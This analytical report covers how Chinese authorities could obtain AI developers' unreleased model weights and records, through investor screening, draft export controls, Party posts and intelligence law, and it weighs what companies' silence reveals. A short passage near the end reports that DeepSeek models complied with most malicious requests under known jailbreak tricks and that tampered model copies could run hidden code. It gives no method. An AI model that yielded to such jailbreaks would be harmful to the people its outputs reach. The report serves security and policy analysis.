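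In late April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, and several other agencies told leading AI firms not to accept American capital in their next funding rounds without prior clearance. The Next Web names Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance among them. That month the commission also ordered the American company Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Several start-ups, including Moonshot, then considered moving their legal home from overseas back to mainland China.

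Through screening, officials learn who wants to invest in a company and come into regular contact with its founders, much as they do through the state's own shareholdings, but screening doesn't give them the company's models or records. It also determines which investors get to know the company well. Before investing, a large American fund would normally ask for documents and promises about the company's legal risks, including any dealings with the security services. An investor approved by Zhejiang officials may be less inclined to ask.

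Moving a company's legal home back to China would extend the Company Law's duty to support a Party organisation to the parent company. The mainland operating company was already subject to Chinese intelligence and data law, so the move changes state access to documents held by the parent more than access to a checkpoint on the operating company's servers.

### From talks to a draft catalogue

In mid-2026 officials considered limiting foreign access to Chinese AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed people, describes meetings over the previous month between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, which covered the most advanced models, including some not yet released.

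One of the three said that officials also talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two said that officials were deeply worried about Mythos and what the United States might do with it against China. The discussion of unreleased models at the meeting suggests that the ministry already knew, at least in general terms, that the companies had models stronger than those on sale.

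On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology formally proposed adding 40 technologies to the national catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, with six on the prohibited list and 17 on the restricted list.

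Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the details for models. A large model offered as a service would be barred from export if its developer had trained it on core data, and would need a licence if the developer had used important data. The core technology of a model would also need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

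- its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, falls well short of the second test. The three-trillion-parameter model that Zhipu was reportedly preparing would meet it easily. A smaller model could still qualify through the ranking, but it could gain or lose that status within weeks as competitors released new models.

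"Core technology" covers more than finished weights. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists key checkpoints, underlying source code, architecture, and methods for training a model and running it faster. If the ministries adopt the draft, Chinese law would for the first time expressly treat a checkpoint as having national security value. Neither the Data Security Law nor the CAC's filing rules do so.

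The draft would also prohibit exports of AI systems that write malicious code and disguise it from defences, if they meet set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence for AI that helps find software flaws once it reaches certain benchmark scores.

The treatment of a restricted model would depend heavily on how it reaches foreign users. The Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters, published the same day, and the law firms' analyses suggest the following.

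| How foreign users get the model | Proposed treatment | What leaves China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through an API or app | Outside the controls | Answers only, if the servers are in China |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | An export, with an automatic licence possible | Weights that the developer still controls |
| On a foreign customer's own servers | An export that needs a licence | Weights |
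| As an open-source release | Automatic licence; no controls once the model is public | Weights, for everyone |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or laptop | Outside the controls | A small model |

The ministry promised that in most cases the company would get an automatic licence as soon as it applied. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what the process would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The columnist Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now (*No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*).

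The consultation closed on 15 November 2026, and the ministries had not published a final catalogue by early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted by the South Korean law firm Yulchon on 1 December, said the final scope was still to be decided. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. The proposed prohibitions and licences therefore had no legal force, but a temporary registration requirement did.

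### What the ministries would learn

Since 16 October, a company has had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any technology on the draft list, even if the export had already begun. The company itself decides whether its technology is on the list. Registration covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, and any change that makes its owner or ultimate controller foreign. The ministry can add other cases. The company declares the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected price.

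Officials learn from a registration of this kind that a model exists and who wants it. The announcement does not require the weights, the source code or a copy of the training data.

A full licence would probably require more, but neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers specify what a developer would have to submit. The tests give some indication. Officials can count a published model's parameters themselves, but for an unreleased model they would need the developer's figures for both parameters and training operations. They would also need the model's scores to judge whether it ranks in the world's top ten, and the results of hacking tests to judge whether it is too good at finding software flaws.

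A licence application could therefore give the ministries information that the CAC's filing system, which covers the subjects a chatbot avoids, does not collect. The Ministry of Commerce could learn which laboratory has the best model for breaking into computers before the public knows the model exists. Like other state organs, the ministry must cooperate with the intelligence agencies, so an MSS officer could learn of the model from the ministry and then request a checkpoint by name.

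Companies could limit what they disclose by serving foreign customers only through an API, which needs no licence. Launching Qwen4-Max without its weights already had commercial advantages for Alibaba, and the draft would add another. A laboratory that never exported a model would have nothing to declare, however capable its models were.

The rules on training data give developers another reason for caution. A model trained on important data is exempt from that test if such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets several other conditions. These include showing that the data did not materially improve the model's core research abilities in the relevant field and that the model does not reproduce the data. If the ministries measured the share in tokens, the training set of a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro was, could include up to 33 billion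 tokens of important data. To use the exemption, a developer would need an accurate record of which training data was important, and officials might ask to see it. The data security rules already gave companies an incentive to classify as little data as possible, and this would strengthen it.

### Controls that face outwards

The travel rules, investor screening and export proposals all treat AI know-how as something China could lose to foreigners. A government that believes this has good reason to want strict controls on staff access inside its AI companies. An engineer working for the CIA could copy a checkpoint as easily as one working for the MSS, and strict controls would make it harder for either to do so. Officials worried about American spies would probably approve of them.

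Such controls may not exist. No published rule requires them for model weights, and DeepSeek's exposed database suggests that its security was weak in early 2025. The company may have improved a great deal since then. A company can collect passports quickly and without any engineering, so the practice reveals little about how well it protects its files.

Such controls would not keep the state out, because management can approve an official's request. The proposed offence of leaking AI technology would not keep it out either. An engineer could go to prison for sending a checkpoint to a rival in California, but copying it for the MSS on the chief executive's instructions would be cooperating with intelligence work.

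The export rules have the same gap. They would apply when technology moves from China to a foreign recipient. A developer that gave its unreleased weights to a local state security bureau would export nothing, so it would need no licence and have nothing to register.

Better controls could even make official requests easier to meet, because a company that knows where each checkpoint is and which engineers can open it could respond faster and with less risk of handing over the wrong copy.

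The controls would make it harder for the Ministry of State Security to recruit an engineer secretly, so the state would have to go through management more often. Managers who receive a direct request have at least a little room to bargain and can decide not to train the next model, which they have no chance to do if an engineer copies files without their knowledge.

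## What developers publish, and what their silence shows

Customers and foreign governments cannot inspect the model checkpoints that Chinese developers store, so they depend on what the companies publish and on occasional leaks. These developers publish a fair amount about security in general, but very little about who can access their unreleased models and almost nothing about requests from officials.

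### What Zhipu and MiniMax tell investors

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Caixin expects StepFun to follow. The Hong Kong exchange requires listed companies to report every year on environmental, social and governance matters, so the two companies must now disclose more than their unlisted rivals.

Zhipu's first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) describes the company's security measures. Each account gets only the access its user's job requires. Staff log in with more than one proof of identity, and the company grants permissions through several levels of approval. Zhipu also encrypts stored data and monitors its network around the clock. A security and compliance committee oversees these measures, and the company reports no data breaches or cybersecurity incidents in 2025.

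A laboratory would need similar controls for its model weights, but Zhipu's information security chapter does not state whether the controls it describes cover them. It does not give the number of staff who can open a checkpoint or how long the company keeps access logs. "Tiered approval" could mean that two people must authorise every copy, or only that a manager signs a form when a new engineer joins. The chapter also does not mention government requests or the role of Party members.

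Zhipu's emergency drills in November 2025 covered a data breach, tampering with core data, a break-in to an external database and phishing. None of the named scenarios was an employee copying a checkpoint, although the breach drill could have included that. Over the year the company held three training sessions on data security and privacy, with 32 attendances in total.

Zhipu also holds certificates under international standards for security, privacy and AI management. A certifier checks that a company's management system fits the standard, but outsiders cannot learn from the certificate who has access to what. For security management, Zhipu cites the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, which a 2022 edition has replaced.

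Zhipu publishes much more detail about how it censors its models than about how it controls who copies them. It filters content with a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, at least fifty times the minimum in the national filing standard. It also gives mainstream media extra weight in its training data and designs its labelling rules around "core socialist values". The CAC's filing rules also concentrate on censorship, which suggests that Zhipu discloses most about the subjects its regulator asks about.

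Zhipu also lists "routine regulatory communications" and government symposiums among the ways it keeps in touch with officials. The list confirms regular contact, which a company in any country might have, but does not show what the two sides discuss.

MiniMax has a stronger commercial reason to reassure foreigners, because it earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists information security and privacy protection among 24 issues that matter to its business. Business teams manage daily risks, the legal team designs and coordinates the system, and internal auditors check that it works. The description of these three groups' roles does not mention model weights.

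MiniMax gives more detail about how to report wrongdoing. Employees, customers and suppliers can report anonymously, and can go straight to the chair of the board's audit committee if managers have a conflict of interest. The policy also recognises a right to report to outside regulators or law enforcement "in accordance with applicable law". An engineer who saw a colleague steal a checkpoint could use this system. It would help much less if the colleague had copied the checkpoint at the MSS's request, because reporting it would reveal intelligence work that the law requires the engineer to keep secret.

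MiniMax also requires internal approval for certain dealings with government officials. The rule is part of its anti-corruption policy, alongside rules on gifts and entertainment, so it may not apply when an official asks for data.

MiniMax spent $252.8 million on research and development in 2025 and attributes the increase over 2024 mainly to cloud services for training. A company that trains on rented computers probably stores some checkpoints on them, at least temporarily. An official might then seek access through the cloud provider, whose staff MiniMax does not manage. Before it listed, MiniMax warned investors that its security practices and outside providers' systems might not prevent improper access, and mentioned employee misconduct as one possible cause.

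### DeepSeek, ByteDance and the rest

DeepSeek has no public shareholders. It admits that it stores users' data in China, but Christakis finds that it has not been transparent about possible access by Chinese authorities under national security laws. It has also given European users no option to store their data elsewhere.

ByteDance's TikTok, which does not operate in mainland China, has published counts of government requests for users' data since 2019. ByteDance therefore has staff who know how to compile such a report, but it has no known equivalent for Doubao, its chatbot in China.

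The evidence of silence is strongest for Zhipu, whose security chapter is detailed enough for the omissions to stand out. It is weaker for Alibaba and Tencent, which publish far more than a start-up does, in two languages, so a customer contract or long annual report may contain useful details that have gone unnoticed. The public record contains roughly these answers to the questions an outsider would ask.

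| Question | Best public answer |
| --- | --- |
| How many people can open unreleased weights? | No known figure from any of the eight developers |
| Does copying weights need a second approval? | Zhipu has several levels of approval for permissions, but their scope is unclear |
| How long does the company keep access logs? | The law requires at least six months for network logs; no known company figure for weights |
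| How often do Chinese officials ask for records? | No known count |
| Where are users' records? | DeepSeek names China |
| Who is the Party secretary, and what is their job? | No known statement from the five start-ups |

### The routes compared

Companies can keep some forms of access secret more easily than others, and one form involves no secrecy at all. Zhipu has public-sector customers and offers to install its models on customers' own servers, so a ministry can get a working model through an ordinary purchase.

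| Route | Who gains access | To what | On demand or standing | Main limit | Would outsiders learn of it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Intelligence Law | State security, police and military intelligence | Any "necessary" help, which could include checkpoints | On demand | Vague legal wording; what managers can negotiate | Almost never |
| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Police and state security | Any data needed for a case or for national security | On demand | Approval that the company may never see | Perhaps, if a case reaches trial |
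| Police inspection | Police and their contractors | Policies, staff lists, sample logs, security flaws | Regular visits | Must relate to the inspection | Rarely |
| CAC filing | CAC and its testers | Documents, test accounts, explanations of training data | At launch, then continuing contact | Internal models need no filing | The approval, but not the documents |
| Export registration | Ministry of Commerce | Description of the technology and the buyer | With each export | Nothing to register without an export | Rarely |
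| Party post | The Party secretary and superiors | What colleagues tell them and what their company job allows | Standing | Account permissions | Sometimes the name, rarely the conversations |
| State shareholding | Funds and any director they appoint | Accounts, and board papers for a director | Standing | Size of stake and terms of the agreement | Often the stake, but not the papers |
| Recruited employee | An intelligence service | Whatever the employee can open | Secret | Access controls and logs | Only if the company catches the person and discloses it |
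| Purchase | The public body that buys | The version the company sells | By contract | Price and contract terms | Sometimes, through tender notices |

Outsiders are most likely to learn about shareholdings, filings and purchases, which don't normally give officials access to unreleased checkpoints. The two intelligence routes could provide that access, but the people involved have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. Even a complete set of company registrations and tender notices would therefore leave out the most important cases.

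Outsiders may also see a Zhipu model on a ministry's server and wrongly infer a secret handover, when the ministry paid for the model or downloaded its published weights.

### Why companies keep quiet

The simplest explanation for the developers' silence is that nobody asks them to publish more. Zhipu reports that it used 20,035.5 tonnes of water in 2025 and gave 13.47 million yuan to good causes, both normal subjects for this kind of report. The exchange's reporting code has shaped the contents far more than any concern about espionage. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance have no listed shares, so they don't have to write such a report.

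Customers have not forced developers to explain their dealings with the state either. According to Christakis, DeepSeek's downloads rose by 960% while foreign regulators were putting the most pressure on it. A company that gains users that fast without explaining these dealings has little commercial reason to start.

Companies also report to regulators instead of the public. A developer that has shown the police its access policies during an inspection and given the CAC a full account of its training data may think it has met its obligations. The regulators publish little of what they receive, and their own secrecy does not encourage companies to be open. Cory writes that no meeting of the Party's cyberspace commission has ever been publicly reported. When the government acted against the American chipmaker Micron in 2023, it cited the security of critical infrastructure but never disclosed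 the facts behind the decision.

Companies stay silent partly because secrecy law makes it unsafe to publish a list of requests made under the National Intelligence Law. Secrecy law does not explain why a company would hide how long it keeps logs or whether it requires a second approval, though cautious lawyers might advise against publishing either because the boundaries of state secrets are vague.

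Commercial caution could explain both omissions. A detailed account of who can reach the weights would help a thief decide whom to approach. Any statement about government requests, even a denial, would prompt more questions from foreign customers. Zhipu, which is already under American trade restrictions and accused of helping the army, may see no benefit in raising the subject.

Some companies may have weak internal controls, as DeepSeek's exposed database and ByteDance's poorly understood internal tools suggest, and prefer not to describe them. If 200 people at a laboratory could copy any checkpoint, it would not want to publish that number, whether or not an official had ever asked for a copy.

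State access would also produce silence, since a company that had given the MSS a model would be legally bound to conceal having done so. The silence might not be complete, though, because the company could still publish a long and accurate chapter on encryption and staff training.

Some companies may be quiet for four or five of these reasons at once, but the reasons lead to different expectations about what else outsiders might see.

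| Explanation | What would support it |
| --- | --- |
| No duty or custom | Companies publish more once an exchange or a large customer requires it |
| Reports go to regulators | Leaked or court-filed inspection records contain the details that the public reports omit |
| Secrecy law | Companies describe their staff controls freely but never count requests |
| Commercial caution | Large customers receive detailed answers under confidentiality agreements |
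| Weak controls | Breaches, failed audits, or former staff who describe open access |
| State access | An order, a log entry for an unexplained copy, or a state tool that matches a model before its release |

StepFun's expected listing may help explain why other companies are silent about access to their models. Its prospectus will be written for investors who have read about export controls and Beijing's influence. If it describes access to model weights in detail, that would suggest other companies are silent largely because they have no duty to disclose. If it describes staff controls but omits official requests, that would point towards secrecy law.

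ByteDance publishes counts of government requests for TikTok, where foreign governments and users expect them, but apparently not for Doubao. Since the company already reports in some markets, it is less likely that it merely lacks the habit, and Chinese law and the lack of local pressure are more plausible explanations. This does not show whether officials have taken anything, because they could have done so whichever explanation is right.

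### Putting numbers on the silence

A short calculation can show how much an analyst should conclude from a developer's silence, meaning that it publishes nothing specific about who can access its models or about official requests. The calculation tests the claim that Chinese officials have, at least once, obtained the developer's unreleased weights or private records through an insider channel.

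Suppose the analyst is initially 30% confident in the claim, a number used only for illustration because nobody has measured the real rate. Suppose also that a company would be silent 95% of the time if officials had obtained access, and 85% of the time if they had not.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such companies, officials have had access at 300, and 285 of those are silent. They have had no access at the other 700, and 595 of those are silent. Officials have therefore had access at 285 of the 880 silent companies, so a company's silence raises the analyst's estimate of the likelihood of access from 30% to about 32%.

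The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.95 divided by 0.85, or about 1.12. A ratio of 1 would mean that silence carried no information.

The result would be very different if only 20% of the companies without state access were silent. Then 140 of the 700 would be silent, giving 425 silent companies in all. Officials would have access at 285 of those, or about 67%.

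| Chance of silence without state access | Likelihood ratio | Belief after silence | Belief if the company publishes instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 1.12 | 32% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 1.58 | 40% | 5% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 67% | 3% |

The first row is closest to the facts. No Chinese rule requires these disclosures, users have not punished companies for omitting them, and secrecy law discourages some of them even at companies that have never received an intelligence request. DeepSeek did not even tell its first European users where it stored their data. A company that leaves out something so basic, and later discloses it, is probably not leaving things out to hide a handover to the state.

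The middle row might suit a developer that depends heavily on foreign customers. MiniMax, for example, would gain more than StepFun from a convincing statement that officials had never accessed its models, so silence from a company in its position would be slightly more informative. But many foreigners would not believe such a statement, which limits the gain.

The silence of eight companies is only slightly stronger evidence of an industry-wide arrangement than the silence of one, because the companies share the same reasons for it. They work under the same secrecy duties, and no rule requires any of them to disclose. Multiplying the 1.12 ratio across all eight companies gives about 2.4, which would raise a 30% belief in such an arrangement to just over 50%, but this calculation wrongly treats each company's silence as independent evidence.

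The last column shows how much more an outsider could learn if a company did publish. Even in the first row, the belief falls from 30% to 12.5%, a much larger change than silence produces. That result assumes that only 5% of companies with state access would publish. This figure is far too low for a general security policy, since a company that had handed over a model could publish such a policy as easily as any other company. A disclosure is informative only to the extent that state access would make it harder to publish.

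### What a published two-person rule would prove

Security specialists would probably most like developers to disclose a rule that two people must approve every copy of a checkpoint. That disclosure would be good evidence of protection against a rogue employee. Suppose ten engineers can copy unreleased weights, and an intelligence officer has a 5% chance of recruiting each of them. If one engineer can act alone, the officer has about a 40% chance of recruiting at least one. If two must cooperate, the chance of recruiting at least two is about 9%.

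These figures hold only if each recruitment is independent of the others. Two friends on the same team, or two members of the same Party branch, might agree more readily, so the real protection would be smaller, though still worth having.

The figures do not apply when the request comes through management, which can tell both employees to cooperate. The company would still have followed its own rule and could truthfully continue to publish it.

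The rule might still make such a request slightly harder to hide. Two employees would know that an unusual copy exists, a third might notice it in the logs, and any of them might disclose it after emigrating. A rule that only managers abroad could waive would do more, but it would require the company to put part of its control over its models outside China.

### How the United States compares

American agencies can also force companies to hand over records and order them to keep quiet about it. The FBI can use a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval, to get details of a customer's account but not the contents of messages. These letters often come with a gag order. For wider surveillance, agencies go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's lawyers.

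In 2007, Yahoo refused to comply with US orders for foreign users' communications, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled against the company, as did the appeal court in 2008. The public did not learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013.

An American company under such an order would therefore also stay silent, so silence proves little in either country. The countries differ in what a company can do about the order. Yahoo could refuse, hire lawyers and argue its case before judges whom the intelligence agencies did not control. A recipient of a national security letter can ask an ordinary federal court to lift the gag.

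American companies can sometimes also contest government demands in public. In 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's phone. Apple refused in an open letter, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. No higher court settled whether the government could demand such work. A Chinese developer that received a comparable request for "technical support" would find it very hard to refuse publicly.

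American companies also publish counts of the requests they receive. They can report national security requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, so a reader cannot tell whether a company received one request or several hundred. They won permission to publish even these ranges in good part because Edward Snowden leaked documents from the National Security Agency in 2013, which the government regarded as a crime, and because several companies went to court.

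When Cory contrasts the two countries, he describes the American system at its best and says little about its secret parts. His main point still holds, because a Chinese company has no independent court to turn to and no known way to publish even a range.

He recommends that the US government implement the principles on trusted government access that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2022. They cover official access to personal data held by companies, and they call for prior approval, transparency, oversight and a remedy for people whom officials have wronged. Article 35 of China's Data Security Law provides for approval but not for public reporting or an independent remedy. The United States meets all four requirements to some degree, though its secret court has obvious weaknesses. The principles do not cover model weights unless the weights contain personal data.

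Neither China nor the United States regularly publishes a count of official requests for model weights. American developers supply models to the military fairly openly. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on how they protected their weights. Like the Chinese filing system, the order sent information about security to officials rather than to the public. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

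Some American developers volunteer more about staff access. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its model weights. As with a similar statement from a Chinese developer, this is the company's own account, and the control would not stop a valid order. In the United States, though, the company could go to court to challenge the official's authority to issue the order.

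### Disclosures that would carry information

A developer could publish how many police requests for users' conversations it receives and how many it fulfils. Criminal requests would be easier to disclose than intelligence requests, because the secrecy duty in the National Intelligence Law covers intelligence work. The figures would give outsiders a first idea of how often police obtain conversations in criminal cases. They would omit intelligence requests, so a low number could give readers false reassurance about intelligence access. Regulators might also object to the figures, and a company that started publishing them and then stopped would prompt questions it could not answer.

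Some Western companies have used that last effect deliberately. They regularly publish a statement, called a warrant canary, that they have received no secret orders. If it disappears, readers can infer that the company may have received one. In China an officer could tell the company to keep publishing the statement, and courts would be unlikely to protect a company that refused.

An outside auditor could check who can open model checkpoints and compare the access logs with the reasons given for each copy. Such an audit would go far beyond the certificates Zhipu holds. The auditor would need to choose which systems to examine and to see any permission changes made by senior managers, because a state request made through management would leave traces there.

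Chinese law makes such an audit awkward for a foreign firm. Logs contain personal information about staff, and the CAC has become stricter about sending personal information abroad. Cory describes a September 2025 case in which the regulator penalised the fashion company Dior for transferring personal information to its French parent without approval. The auditor could work inside China instead, but its local employees would have the same secrecy duties as the developer's employees.

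A company could make its access logs hard to alter unnoticed, so that auditors would not have to rely as much on trust. Each evening it would publish a short digital fingerprint of that day's log, which would reveal nothing about the models. If a manager later changed an entry, an auditor who recomputed the fingerprint would find that it no longer matched the published one. The method would not catch copies that were never logged, such as one an engineer took from a backup disk.

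**Hosting outside China.** Customers who run published weights on their own computers protect their conversations, but the model's own weaknesses remain. Christakis cites tests of DeepSeek models on local machines, which a US government centre published in October 2025. When testers used known tricks for getting round safety training, the models complied with 94% to 100% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. Newer versions may do better. Customers also have to check that they have the official files, since researchers found altered copies of DeepSeek's models that could run hidden code.

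Hosting by an American cloud company offers similar protection from Beijing, but the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts demand data that American companies store abroad. A European customer who wants neither government to have its records would need a European host.

None of these arrangements protects the unreleased checkpoints, which stay with the developer. A company could encrypt those files and give part of the key to a trustee abroad, so that nobody in China could open a stored copy alone. But engineers would still have to decrypt the weights to train or run the model, and someone could copy them then. The trustee would also have to be free to refuse access, and a Chinese parent company could dismiss a trustee it employed. Beijing might also object because it fears losing AI technology to foreigners.

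A developer could publish how many staff can read unreleased weights and how many can copy them off the company's systems. A figure such as "fewer than 20" would help foreign customers judge the risk of theft without naming anyone, and an auditor could easily check it against the list of accounts. A small group is easier to protect from recruiters, but it also makes it easier to keep a request made through management secret.

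**Party posts.** Companies could name their Party secretary, describe the secretary's job and say whether it includes access to models or users' records. Managers at CVTE and NetEase told foreign academics about their secretaries' positions, so this information is not always secret. A secretary who runs staff events would be much less of a concern than one who supervises the security team. The disclosure could not cover what a secretary hears from colleagues who are Party members, and a company could comply by choosing a secretary with a harmless-sounding title.
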